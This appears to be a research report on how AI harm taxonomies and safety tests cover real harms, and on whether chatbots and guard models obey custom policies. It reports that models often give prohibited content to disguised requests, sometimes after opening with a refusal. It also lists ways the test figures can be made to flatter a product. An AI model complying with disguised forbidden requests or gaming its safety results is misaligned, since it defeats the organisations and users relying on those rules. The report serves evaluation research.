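The three subjects correspond closely to three of the 12 risks in NIST's generative AI profile: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, an organization that used the profile as its minimum could lose a quarter of its categories without any change in its product. Nobody is likely to demand the removal of categories covering nerve gas or child sexual abuse, but most companies already prohibit those. A minimum matters most for categories that somebody wants to drop, and those are also the most likely to be removed after an election.

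The administration has changed official vocabulary much faster. In October, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department had extended the president's new term for AI to its emails, speeches, websites and job titles. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems. The renaming shows how directly a president can influence the wording of a technical standard, although it doesn't remove any harms from a list.

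Governments can also have a stake in what counts as harm because they are AI customers. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of Defense wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of AI, and the department is part of the government that proposes and enforces much of that law. Rules set by an independent regulator or an international treaty would be harder for one administration to rewrite, but adding a new harm to them would also take longer.

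The US government has moved toward letting organizations design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method, released in August, for building customized evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests. The White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that month, but it had not released the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check which harms the framework covers or whether a developer has followed it.

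## Do the lists cover the harms that occur?

AILuminate and the clinic's first list both leave out the cancer follow-up booked for the wrong month. One missing harm doesn't show that either list is bad. The useful measure is coverage, meaning what share of the harms that matter for a system are both listed in its taxonomy and sampled by its tests. A list can miss harms in three ways, and each needs its own test.

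1. **Does the list name the harm?** The cancer follow-up fails this test on both lists.
2. **Does the definition catch real cases?** The clinic's list includes privacy, but a policy that covers only leaked card numbers would miss the leak of the ex-wife's appointment.
3. **Do the tests sample the harm in proportion to its frequency and severity?** Even with a better definition, all 100 privacy messages might come from strangers asking for medical records. A low violation rate would then reveal little about a former husband who knows her date of birth.

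Most of the published evidence concerns the first test, because it only requires comparing two lists of names. The second test requires real cases, and the third requires data on how often each harm occurs, which hardly anyone has.

### What published frameworks leave out

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest attempt at the first test. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out in *The AI Risk Repository* to collect the general frameworks that classify AI risks. In April 2024 they searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers, followed citations both to and from the papers they found, and asked experts what they had missed. They extracted each risk as its original authors had presented it. Then they sorted the risks into the existing classification that fit best, and kept revising its categories where risks didn't fit.

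This produced two taxonomies. One sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether they arise before or after deployment. The other sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation, each with subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team has since added 31 frameworks in three rounds.

| | 2024 version | Current version |
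|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 43 | 74 |
| Risks extracted | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average number of subdomains per framework | 7 | 8 |
| Range | 2 to 16 | 1 to 20 |

The additional subdomain covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or passing on each other's errors. Only 7% of the frameworks mention these risks, and only two of the 74 mention the welfare and rights of AI systems. CSET found similar gaps when it used a language model to classify more than 950 governance documents. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the three least covered subdomains.

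The average of eight subdomains out of 24 overstates the gaps in coverage. A framework written for chatbots has little reason to cover competition between AI developers, and some subdomains, such as governance failure, are more causes of harm than harms themselves. The average also doesn't measure the coverage of organization-specific taxonomies, because Slattery and colleagues excluded frameworks limited to a single sector or location.

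However, the 24 subdomains came from the frameworks themselves. If all 74 missed a harm, the repository probably misses it too, and the omission doesn't lower any framework's score. So true coverage could also be lower than the average suggests.

The subdomains are also too broad. The cancer follow-up fits under "lack of capability or robustness", which covers almost any way an AI system can perform unreliably. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. If the clinic did so, its list would technically pass the first test, but a receptionist who read that phrase might never think of appointments. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the subdomains consistently, and they don't record how likely or severe each risk is.

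### What 210 benchmarks sample

Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence on what safety tests contain. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI fairness, plus preprints, for papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They coded the benchmarks in batches until new patterns stopped appearing, after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. Two of the five first coded the same ten items and compared labels. All five then divided up the work, and a second person checked each assignment.

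Each benchmark was classified with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **People are aware of the risk** | 170 | 33 |
| **People overlook the risk** | 5 | 2 |

The 170 in the first cell (81%) test only predefined, known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new forms of an expected problem, for example by generating jailbreaks that nobody has tried. Five cover failures that other researchers have documented but safety testers tend to ignore, such as a system performing worse on data unlike its training data. Only two look for behavior that nobody had predicted, such as herding among groups of AI agents.

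Yu and colleagues' figures show that very few benchmark designers look for harms missing from the existing lists, so a gap could last until somebody gets hurt. The 81% isn't the share of harms that benchmarks miss, because Yu and colleagues didn't count the harms that no benchmark covers. A test with fixed prompts needs a known target, but 170 such tests could together cover a great many harms.

They also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. These rates don't measure severity, which is half of the third test.

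Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. Three concern coverage and ask designers to publish a benchmark's known blind spots, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do, search beyond fixed prompts, and treat well-known machine learning failures as safety problems. Another three concern risk and ask designers to adjust failure rates for real use, justify any severity levels, and report uncertainty. The rest ask them to define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models and instructions, draw prompts from real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with the people it affects. Yu and colleagues warn that their own counts show trends, not precise measurements.

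They used Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to illustrate the adjustment for real use. For each kind of content, they multiplied how often the model failed to refuse prompts based on AIR 2024 by how often that content appears in WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. The last column below restates their results per 100,000 messages.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real use | Expected failures per 100,000 messages |
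|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are close, but failures involving sexual content would occur almost ten times as often. WildChat's users aren't typical of all chatbot users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gaps.

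If a tester divided 1,000 prompts among the table's four categories in proportion to real use, only about seven would concern self-harm, too few to measure it reliably. It makes more sense to write many prompts for every serious harm and weight the results by frequency and severity afterward. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category are therefore a reasonable design for measuring each harm.

### Checking a list against recorded incidents

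A tester can check the first two kinds of coverage at once by trying to file harms that have already happened under the list's categories. The usual source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative writes in *How is AI harming us?* that its AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify 1,600 of these incidents.

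The tracker's builders found that the repository's 24 subdomains weren't enough for this job. As the AI Incident Database explains, they describe types of risk and leave out some types of harm that policymakers would want to count. The tracker therefore has a second list of 13 harm categories, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes. Ten are based on an earlier taxonomy from CSET and include physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights. The MIT team added three:

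- psychological harm
- epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to tell what is true
- child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Each category has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and one incident can count under several categories. The additions suggest that even a list written specifically to record AI harm had no clear place for some important harms.

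However, people find it hard to agree on how severe an incident was. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was low, and ten incidents is a very small sample. The tracker is more useful for finding missing categories than for deciding how much weight each one deserves.

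### A list for children

*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) combines expert advice with incidents. Kong first drew categories from five guides on AI and children, published by the American Psychological Association and two child safety organizations. Kong then searched two incident databases for words such as "student" and "teens" and judged 90 of the roughly 250 results relevant. The final list has six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

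Most of the 90 incidents fit categories that the experts had already named. This is encouraging for expert lists, but Kong points out that reported incidents tend to be extreme cases. The six categories were also broad, so few incidents were likely to fall outside them.

Kong then tested whether guard models would catch harms in the education category. Thirteen incidents described someone interacting with an AI system. A small language model turned each into five requests that a student might have made, and Kong added 65 safe prompts to these 65 unsafe ones. Three versions of Meta's Llama Guard caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe prompts. Two of the versions did not flag a request to find a way to cheat on a math test with AI.

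Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition of harm. Of the 65 unsafe prompts, 37 concern cheating, which, like tipping on Roblox, a general guard model has little reason to flag. A school might want to block those requests, while a company selling a general assistant to adults might not. The test is also small. With 65 prompts, a measured rate of 50% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%. Kong recommends involving teachers and other experts throughout, partly because the definitions of unsafe content are still vague.

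A larger study suggests that filters could miss much of the harm to children even with better definitions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The most common harms were psychological or concerned children's dignity and how AI systems portray them. These harms occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance and deployment problems than alongside defects in the model. The researchers call for measures such as age checks and proof of consent before anyone depicts a child, but a benchmark that grades a chatbot's replies can't show whether a company has either.

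### What incident reports miss

An incident reaches these databases only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which combines three of the main collections, notes that all their incidents come from publicly available news media. The clinic's wrong booking would probably not make the news.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker doesn't capture harm that builds up gradually, such as the loss of jobs across an industry, because it rates incidents one at a time. The AI Incident Database (2026) says that reports in languages other than English are especially important because many scams exploit people or institutions that victims trust locally.

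The reports also overrepresent incidents that journalists find interesting. About half of recently reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Deepfake scams are a serious problem, but these reports don't show that they make up half of all AI harm. If a clinic used this database to set the test weights for its booking assistant, it would spend much of its effort testing for fake videos, which the assistant can't make.

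Incident totals depend on each database's definitions and counting method. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for the OECD's monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards. The two define incidents slightly differently. The OECD's system also groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can count an incident twice if another article appears months later. The paper still describes the databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

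Reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. The trend is hard to interpret because more harm, more AI use and more interest from journalists could each explain part of the rise. NASA runs a much older voluntary reporting system for aviation and states that the reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

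Incident databases are weakest on disasters that haven't happened yet, so testers have to rely on expert judgment for these. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. According to MIT Sloan, the experts thought the most severe harms over the next five years were most likely to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the experts gave each subdomain more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even assuming practical safeguards.

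These opinions are about the world as a whole, so the clinic can't use them to set its weights. But tests based on them would be very different from tests based on the incident reports, with more on weapons and fewer on deepfake scams.

### Estimating the harms on neither list

Comparing two imperfect lists can give a rough estimate of how many harms both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

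As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two teams independently write lists of harms for the same product. The first has 20 categories, the second has 15, and 10 appear on both. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the harms there are, its 20 categories imply a total of 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different categories. The estimate therefore leaves 5 that are on neither list.

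The calculation fails if one team copies from the other. Suppose the second team copies three categories from the first list instead of finding three new ones. The lists still have 20 and 15 categories, but now they share 13, so the estimated total drops to about 23. Together the teams have named 22, three fewer than they would have without copying, yet only about one category seems to be missing. If there really are 30, eight are missing.

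Organizations often borrow from each other's lists. MLCommons drew on existing taxonomies, and GovTech recommends doing so. Even teams that never read each other's work can produce similar lists, because both will think of self-harm and both may forget wrong bookings. An estimate from two public lists is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. If the teams used different names for two of the ten shared harms and nobody noticed, it would rise from 30 to about 38. The estimate also depends on how finely each team divides its categories, so the method would be meaningless for comparing AIR 2024's 314 entries with AILuminate's 12. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to a better-defined problem, AI agents' actions that are missing from logs, and still sets six conditions for using it.

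A deployer with real conversations could estimate how likely the next one is to contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on Good-Turing estimation, a classic method that counts the kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. Many one-off failures suggest that other kinds remain unseen. If the clinic reviewed 400 conversations and eight kinds of failure turned up only once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind would be about 8 ÷ 400, or 2%.

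*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) goes further by calculating an upper bound on this probability that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The method also works when a session contains several failures. Someone still has to decide when two failures are the same. In part of the study, a language model did this by judging whether the same fix would deal with both. A reviewer must also recognize each failure, which depends on how the policy defines failure. The probability of new failures can be low even when a disastrous one remains possible, because the method counts kinds of failure without weighing their severity.

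### Has anyone compared the two kinds of list?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a public taxonomy and an organization-specific one that uses the same product and the same record of harms.

The studies closest to answering this question test general guard models on specialist lists. Bloomberg's researchers did this for finance, Roblox for games and Kong for education, and in each case the general models missed a lot of what the specialist list counted as harmful. This is fairly good evidence that general filters leave out harms that matter in particular settings. These studies can't show what the specialist lists leave out, because those lists determined which answers counted as correct. Roblox's benchmark, for example, wouldn't penalize a guard model for letting dangerous medical advice through.

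Rowe and colleagues compared an expert list with their Reddit list, but that doesn't settle the question either, because neither list belonged to an organization testing its own product.

More is known about public lists because anyone can read them. They usually cover only some of the recognized types of risk, and a benchmark built on one can include many test items for a harm and still measure it poorly, as AILuminate does with fasting advice. Companies rarely publish enough about their own lists for outsiders to check their coverage. Arguments that it is better than that of public lists rely mostly on plausible examples, like GovTech's drug-laced vapes, while arguments that it is worse rely mostly on companies' incentives.

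A small comparison of the two lists wouldn't be expensive. The clinic could record every complaint, corrected booking and near miss for six months. Two people who hadn't written either list could then sort the cases under the clinic's categories and under AILuminate's, note which cases fit no category, and rate how serious each case was. They would also need to read a random sample of ordinary conversations to find harms that nobody complained about.

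## Do AI systems follow a custom list?

Suppose the clinic adds a category for wrong bookings to its list, and its new privacy policy lets the assistant discuss an appointment only with the patient. This rule doesn't protect the ex-wife if the assistant has it in its instructions but answers her former husband anyway, and the guard model lets the reply through. Researchers have tested chatbots and guard models on rules of this kind, and the results are mostly poor, though how poor depends heavily on the test.

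### Eight invented organizations

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots obey an organization's lists of allowed and forbidden topics. They invented eight organizations, one each in the car industry, government, finance, healthcare, travel, telecoms, education and recruitment. The healthcare organization is very similar to the clinic. Its chatbot may give clinic locations and explain how to book, but it may not diagnose, recommend prescriptions, adjust doses or plan treatment.

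A language model wrote questions for each policy, and a second model threw out those that didn't match the policy they were supposed to test. That left 5,920 questions of four kinds:

- **Allowed, direct (384):** plain requests for something the policy permits.
- **Allowed, but suspicious (2,177):** requests that only look forbidden. In one, a colleague has collapsed clutching their chest, and the user asks which entrance the ambulance should use.
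- **Forbidden, direct (516):** plain requests for something the policy prohibits.
- **Forbidden, disguised (2,843):** requests whose wording hides their purpose, sometimes inside a long story.

The researchers put each organization's policies into the chatbot's standing instructions and used GPT-5-mini to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model handled correctly, averaged over the eight organizations.

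| Model | Allowed, direct | Allowed, but suspicious | Forbidden, direct | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 92% | 27% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 | 98% | 91% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 90% | 25% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 80% | 37% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98% | 83% | 40% | 19% |

All seven models answered nearly all direct requests that were allowed, but they correctly refused only 13% to 40% of those that were forbidden. (The paper's abstract calls these forbidden requests "adversarial", but the detailed results give this range for direct requests.) In the healthcare scenario, GPT-5 correctly refused one of 60 direct forbidden requests and none of the 343 disguised ones.

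These figures may make chatbots look worse at following a policy than they are, because the scoring rule counts a forbidden request as handled only if the chatbot explicitly refuses. For example, if a carmaker's policy forbids any mention of rivals and a customer asks how its new model compares with a rival's, a chatbot that gives only the new model's crash-test ratings has obeyed the policy. It would probably still fail the test because it didn't refuse.

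The scoring rule probably doesn't explain most of the failures on disguised requests. Choi and colleagues sorted the failed replies of four models by hand. In two open models, at least 80% of the failures gave the prohibited content without refusing. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, more than 60% began with a refusal and then gave the content. The researchers don't describe a similar check for direct requests, so the scoring rule could explain more of those failures.

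The organizations were also invented, and most of the models date from 2025. The results are a warning about that generation of chatbots, but a weaker guide to what the clinic would buy today.

Choi and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the chatbot more firmly to refuse changed the scores by less than three points. A small filter in front of the chatbot stopped about 97% of direct forbidden requests and 54% to 61% of disguised ones. But it also blocked nearly two-thirds of the allowed questions that looked suspicious, so the person waiting for the ambulance might get no answer. Training was the most promising remedy. A model trained on seven of the organizations went from 0% to about 60% on disguised requests at the eighth, and still answered most of the allowed questions.

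### When several rules apply at once

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models but didn't require a refusal. For every question, the researchers wrote down in advance what a good reply must include and avoid. If a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to order, for example, a good reply describes the dishes but declines to give personal medical advice, which the chatbot isn't allowed to offer.

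Researchers built 30 simulated companies with 882 rules between them. When a question involved a single rule, the five models tested got 2.4% to 4.2% wrong. When it involved several, the error rate across nine models ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The single-rule result is hard to reconcile with the refusal rates in COMPASS. The single-rule test used newer models, its scoring accepts partial answers, and some of its questions concern things the chatbot is allowed to do. Its judge also missed about 30% of the errors that people found. Nobody seems to have applied both scoring methods to the same replies, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from better models.

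Liu and colleagues report that 47.6% of 1,000 real exchanges from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy, and that these went wrong about three times as often as the rest.

For seven of the nine models, the hardest rules to follow were those that require a check before the chatbot acts. When questions encouraged the chatbot to release information before making the check, 55.2% of the replies were wrong. The rule that protects the ex-wife is one of these, because the assistant may read out an appointment only after confirming who is asking.

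These error rates don't predict how often a chatbot would fail with ordinary customers, because Liu and colleagues selected difficult questions. Two chatbots failed 4.0% of the time when a model wrote the questions straight from the policies, and 31.9% of the time when the researchers used their full method, which finds rules that conflict. A clinic that wrote its own test could therefore get a very good or a very bad score for the same assistant, depending on how it chose the questions.

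Liu and colleagues also asked each of three live city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, 30 questions and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong. They based the questions on public policy documents, so a chatbot may have failed some of them only because its city had given it different instructions.

### Guard models that receive the rules at run time

The clinic could instead rely on a guard model to catch the assistant's errors. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to apply whatever policy an organization supplies. They have in mind companies like Air Canada, which had to honor refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake.

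The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies with matching simulated conversations. For testing, they made a separate set of 543 conversations, called DynaBench, whose policies have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 13.1% on DynaBench, while the 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard scored about 73%. The team also tested Qwen3, a general-purpose model, and found that its accuracy fell as the number of rules rose.

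Zhang and colleagues object that many DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", have little to do with safety. Their own benchmark, SafePyramid, has 1,000 conversations in ten areas adapted from AILuminate. Each conversation comes with three policies, which makes 3,000 policies and 61,699 different rules. The policies have three levels of difficulty:

- **Level 0** has about 16 rules per policy, and each rule stands alone.
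- **Level 1** has about 29, including exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter.
- **Level 2** has about 33, with a similar structure but an invented vocabulary, so that a model can't fall back on what it already treats as unsafe.

A conversation usually breaks five to seven rules, and the table shows how often each system identified exactly those rules. Some guard models can only output yes or no, so Zhang and colleagues tested them on one rule at a time.

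| System | Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | Whole policy | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger) | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger) | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
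| ShieldLM 14B | One rule at a time | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This scoring is very strict. A model that judges each rule correctly about 96% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 54% on a 16-rule policy, as GPT-5.5 did at Level 0. At the same accuracy, it would score about 33% on a 29-rule policy, close to GPT-5.5's 35.3% at Level 1. So Level 1 may be harder for GPT-5.5 mainly because the policies are longer. The same calculation gives about 28% for Level 2, but GPT-5.5 scored less than half of that, so the unfamiliar vocabulary also seems to make the task harder.

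Zhang and colleagues examined the models' errors. At Level 0, models often matched a keyword and missed the context. For example, GPT-5.5 could conclude that the chatbot endorsed a statement it had quoted or denied. At Level 1, models applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a condition as a broken rule instead of using it to decide whether another rule was broken.

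Asking about one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard far more than it helped GPT-5.5, which suggests that smaller guard models struggle to combine the rules in a long policy. But the researchers had already worked out which exceptions and conditions went with each rule, and the clinic would have to do that itself. The benchmark also has no human scores, so nobody knows how well the clinic's lawyer would do on a 33-rule policy in an invented vocabulary.

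Training a model on some policies may not help it follow new ones. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that training a small guard model on one collection of policies raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on other cases from that collection, but made little difference on another benchmark, DynaBench. Roblox's guard model had a similar problem when it had not been trained on Roblox's rules.

### The same picture under different rules

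A guard model can do well on many tests without following the policy it is given. If the policy forbids graphic violence, a guard that already flags graphic violence by default gets the right answer whether or not it uses the policy. One way to test whether it uses the policy is to change the policy, keep the content the same, and check whether the guard's answer changes to match.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply different policies to the same image. A photograph of a naked body, for example, might be acceptable under a medical education policy but not under a family platform's. The paper's benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every image is acceptable in some cases and prohibited in others. A "policy shift score" gives a model credit only when it correctly handles a change in whether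 an image is allowed.

A guard model that Song and colleagues trained for the purpose scored highest, at 72.1 out of 100. The best model from outside the team, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, and a small Qwen model scored zero. On one half of the benchmark, that Qwen model gave the right verdict in 66% of cases but still scored zero for policy shifts. An organization that looked only at accuracy could easily think the model was following its rules.

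The specially trained guard was also less accurate on policies unlike those in its training, dropping from 86% to 70%, below Gemini's 78%. People who judged the images were right about 89% of the time, so the policies were clear enough for a person to apply.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used five policies, ranging from one that treats every image as safe to one that prohibits a picture of a couple embracing. For their benchmark, SafeEditBench, they also used an image editor to remove the offending detail from each unsafe image, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, so that a guardrail couldn't rely on the general look of the scene.

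Overall scores ranged from 5.2 for QwenGuard-3B, a small guard model, to 49.4 for the researchers' own model. Training on a single policy was one cause of the gap. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, a model labeled everything safe and scored zero under the other four. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matched its training but 32.8 on this one.

Piao and colleagues also blame a conflict between counterintuitive policies and what the models had already learned about safety. That is plausible, but their scores are weak evidence for it. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every image would have an F1 score of about 74%. Two general-purpose models scored 70% and 73% under that policy, and they may just have flagged a lot of images.

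### The same rules in another language

A guard model should change its verdict when the rules change, but not when they are only reworded. Pakzad and Nissani, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested the second requirement for Mozilla.ai by giving guard models the same policy in English and in Farsi. The policy was for chatbots that advise asylum seekers, for whom a harmless-looking answer can be dangerous. For example, a suggestion to contact one's embassy could expose a political refugee to the government they fled.

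They put 30 questions, each in both languages, to three chatbots and had three guards assess the replies. Two of the guards, Glider and FlowJudge, scored replies on a five-point scale, while the third, based on GPT-5-nano, only passed or failed them. Changing the language of the policy moved Glider's score by at least two points for 22 to 32 of each chatbot's 60 replies. FlowJudge's score almost never moved that much, but it was lenient with nearly every reply, so this may not show real consistency. The GPT-5-nano guard reversed its verdict on 10% to 21% of replies.

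The guards also invented reasons, more often when Farsi was involved. Glider criticized one reply for misusing names that did not appear in it, and a guard using the Farsi policy assumed that a user was Syrian when the question did not mention nationality. The trial was small, and one person supplied all the human scores. Glider ran only once, so some of its changes may be random.

### Is the model, the policy or the scoring at fault?

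All three contribute, and how much each contributes depends on the test. The image benchmarks and the Farsi trial give the clearest evidence that the models are partly at fault. People could apply the image policies, yet many guard models hardly responded when the policy changed. In the Farsi trial, a translation with the same meaning reversed the verdict, so the wording of the rule can't be the whole explanation.

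Some rules, however, contain nothing a chatbot can follow. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including AI companies' specifications, financial regulations and AI laws. A panel of three language models classified only 489 of them as ones an assistant could obey or break in a single reply or action. Most of the others bind a company, a committee or a records system. The clinic can't learn much by testing the assistant against a rule such as "keep patient records secure". The panel was also unreliable on some documents. For example, a human expert agreed with the panel on only half of the obligations it had accepted from analytical reports on finance.

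Scoring can also change the results a great deal. When Rhodes and Singer had two other judge models rescore the same stored replies, one system's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of the systems stayed the same. In a study by Liu and colleagues, a judge model's verdicts matched people's on 80.5% of replies when it had a note of what each reply should include and avoid, but on only 56.5% when it had just the company's full list of policies. With only the list, it missed about three-quarters of the errors.

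Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than any single failure rate. The very low refusal rates in COMPASS are probably due in part to its scoring rule and its use of older models, since newer models did well on single rules. But models still often fail when rules interact or use unfamiliar terms, and using a different judge is unlikely to eliminate all of those failures.

The clinic could find out which problem it has with a few checks on a test copy of the assistant:

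1. **The policy:** Two staff members who didn't write the policy separately judge the same 50 replies. If they often disagree, the policy needs rewriting.
2. **The scoring:** The installer compares the LLM judge's labels with the ones the staff agreed on, then has another judge model rescore the same replies. If the labels or the score change much, the scoring is at fault.
3. **The model:** The installer changes one rule and asks the same questions again, then restores the rule in different words and asks once more. The answers should change the first time and change back the second.

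For the third check, the clinic could temporarily let a patient's named contact hear appointment times, and list the former husband as his ex-wife's contact. The assistant should tell him the time under this rule and refuse under the original one. If it tells him under both, it is ignoring the original rule.

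## Can a list be written to flatter the product?

Suppose the clinic's board thinks a 10% violation rate is too high and asks for a better result next quarter. The installer could improve the assistant, or the manager could take medical advice off the list. That category produced 30 of the 40 violations, so removing it would lower the rate from 40 in 400 (10%) to 10 in 300 (3.3%), even though patients would get the same replies as before.

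The table shows six ways to make the clinic's figures look better without making the assistant any safer.

| Change | What the clinic does | Effect on the figures | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a category | Drops medical advice | Overall rate falls from 10% to 3.3% | The manager assumes patients will only ask about bookings |
| Narrow a definition | Counts only advice that names a drug, which 6 of the 30 replies do | Overall rate falls from 10% to 4% | The old definition caught harmless replies |
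| Merge categories | Combines medical advice, privacy and harassment | Worst category falls from 30% to 11.7%; overall rate stays at 10% | A short list is easier to manage |
| Use a catch-all | Labels 27 of the 30 medical violations "other" | Medical advice falls from 30% to 3%; overall rate stays at 10% | The reviewer isn't sure which category fits |
| Move the pass mark | Raises it from 5% to 30% | No rate changes, but medical advice passes | The 5% was arbitrary anyway |
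| Delete a generated category | Strikes medical advice from a model's draft list before testing | Overall rate is 3.3%, and nobody ever sees 10% | The reviewer thinks the category is irrelevant |

All six can happen without bad intent, and readers can't tell the reason from the figures alone. The timing of a change is a better clue. A manager who raises the pass mark after medical advice has failed the test looks more suspicious than one who set it at 30% beforehand.

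A late change to the definition can still be right. Suppose a doctor reads the 30 medical violations and finds that in 20 of them the assistant correctly repeated the receptionists' fasting sheet. Narrowing the definition to exclude those replies would correct a mistake, and the overall rate would rightly fall to 5% (20 in 400). Somebody has to read the replies to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or only makes the product look safer.

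### Broad labels in a European database

Social media companies provide the most evidence on how organizations fit their own rules into a shared list. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason each time they remove or restrict something, and to send that reason to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms must file each decision under one category from a fixed list, which originally had 14 categories.

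One of the original categories was "scope of platform service", for content that doesn't belong on the platform. It covered nudity, age restrictions, banned goods and language requirements, which have little in common. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million decisions that eight social media platforms submitted in the first two months. The platforms filed 49% of them under this category. They could have added a second, more informative category, but did so in fewer than one in 100,000 decisions.

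TikTok submitted 64% of those decisions, so the 49% mostly reflects how one company labels its decisions. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared the eight platforms separately, using 353 million decisions from the first 100 days. The broad category, scope of platform service, was still the most common on five of them: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. A platform could file a nude photo under either that category or pornography. So if two platforms' figures differed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the platforms had removed different things or labeled the same things differently.

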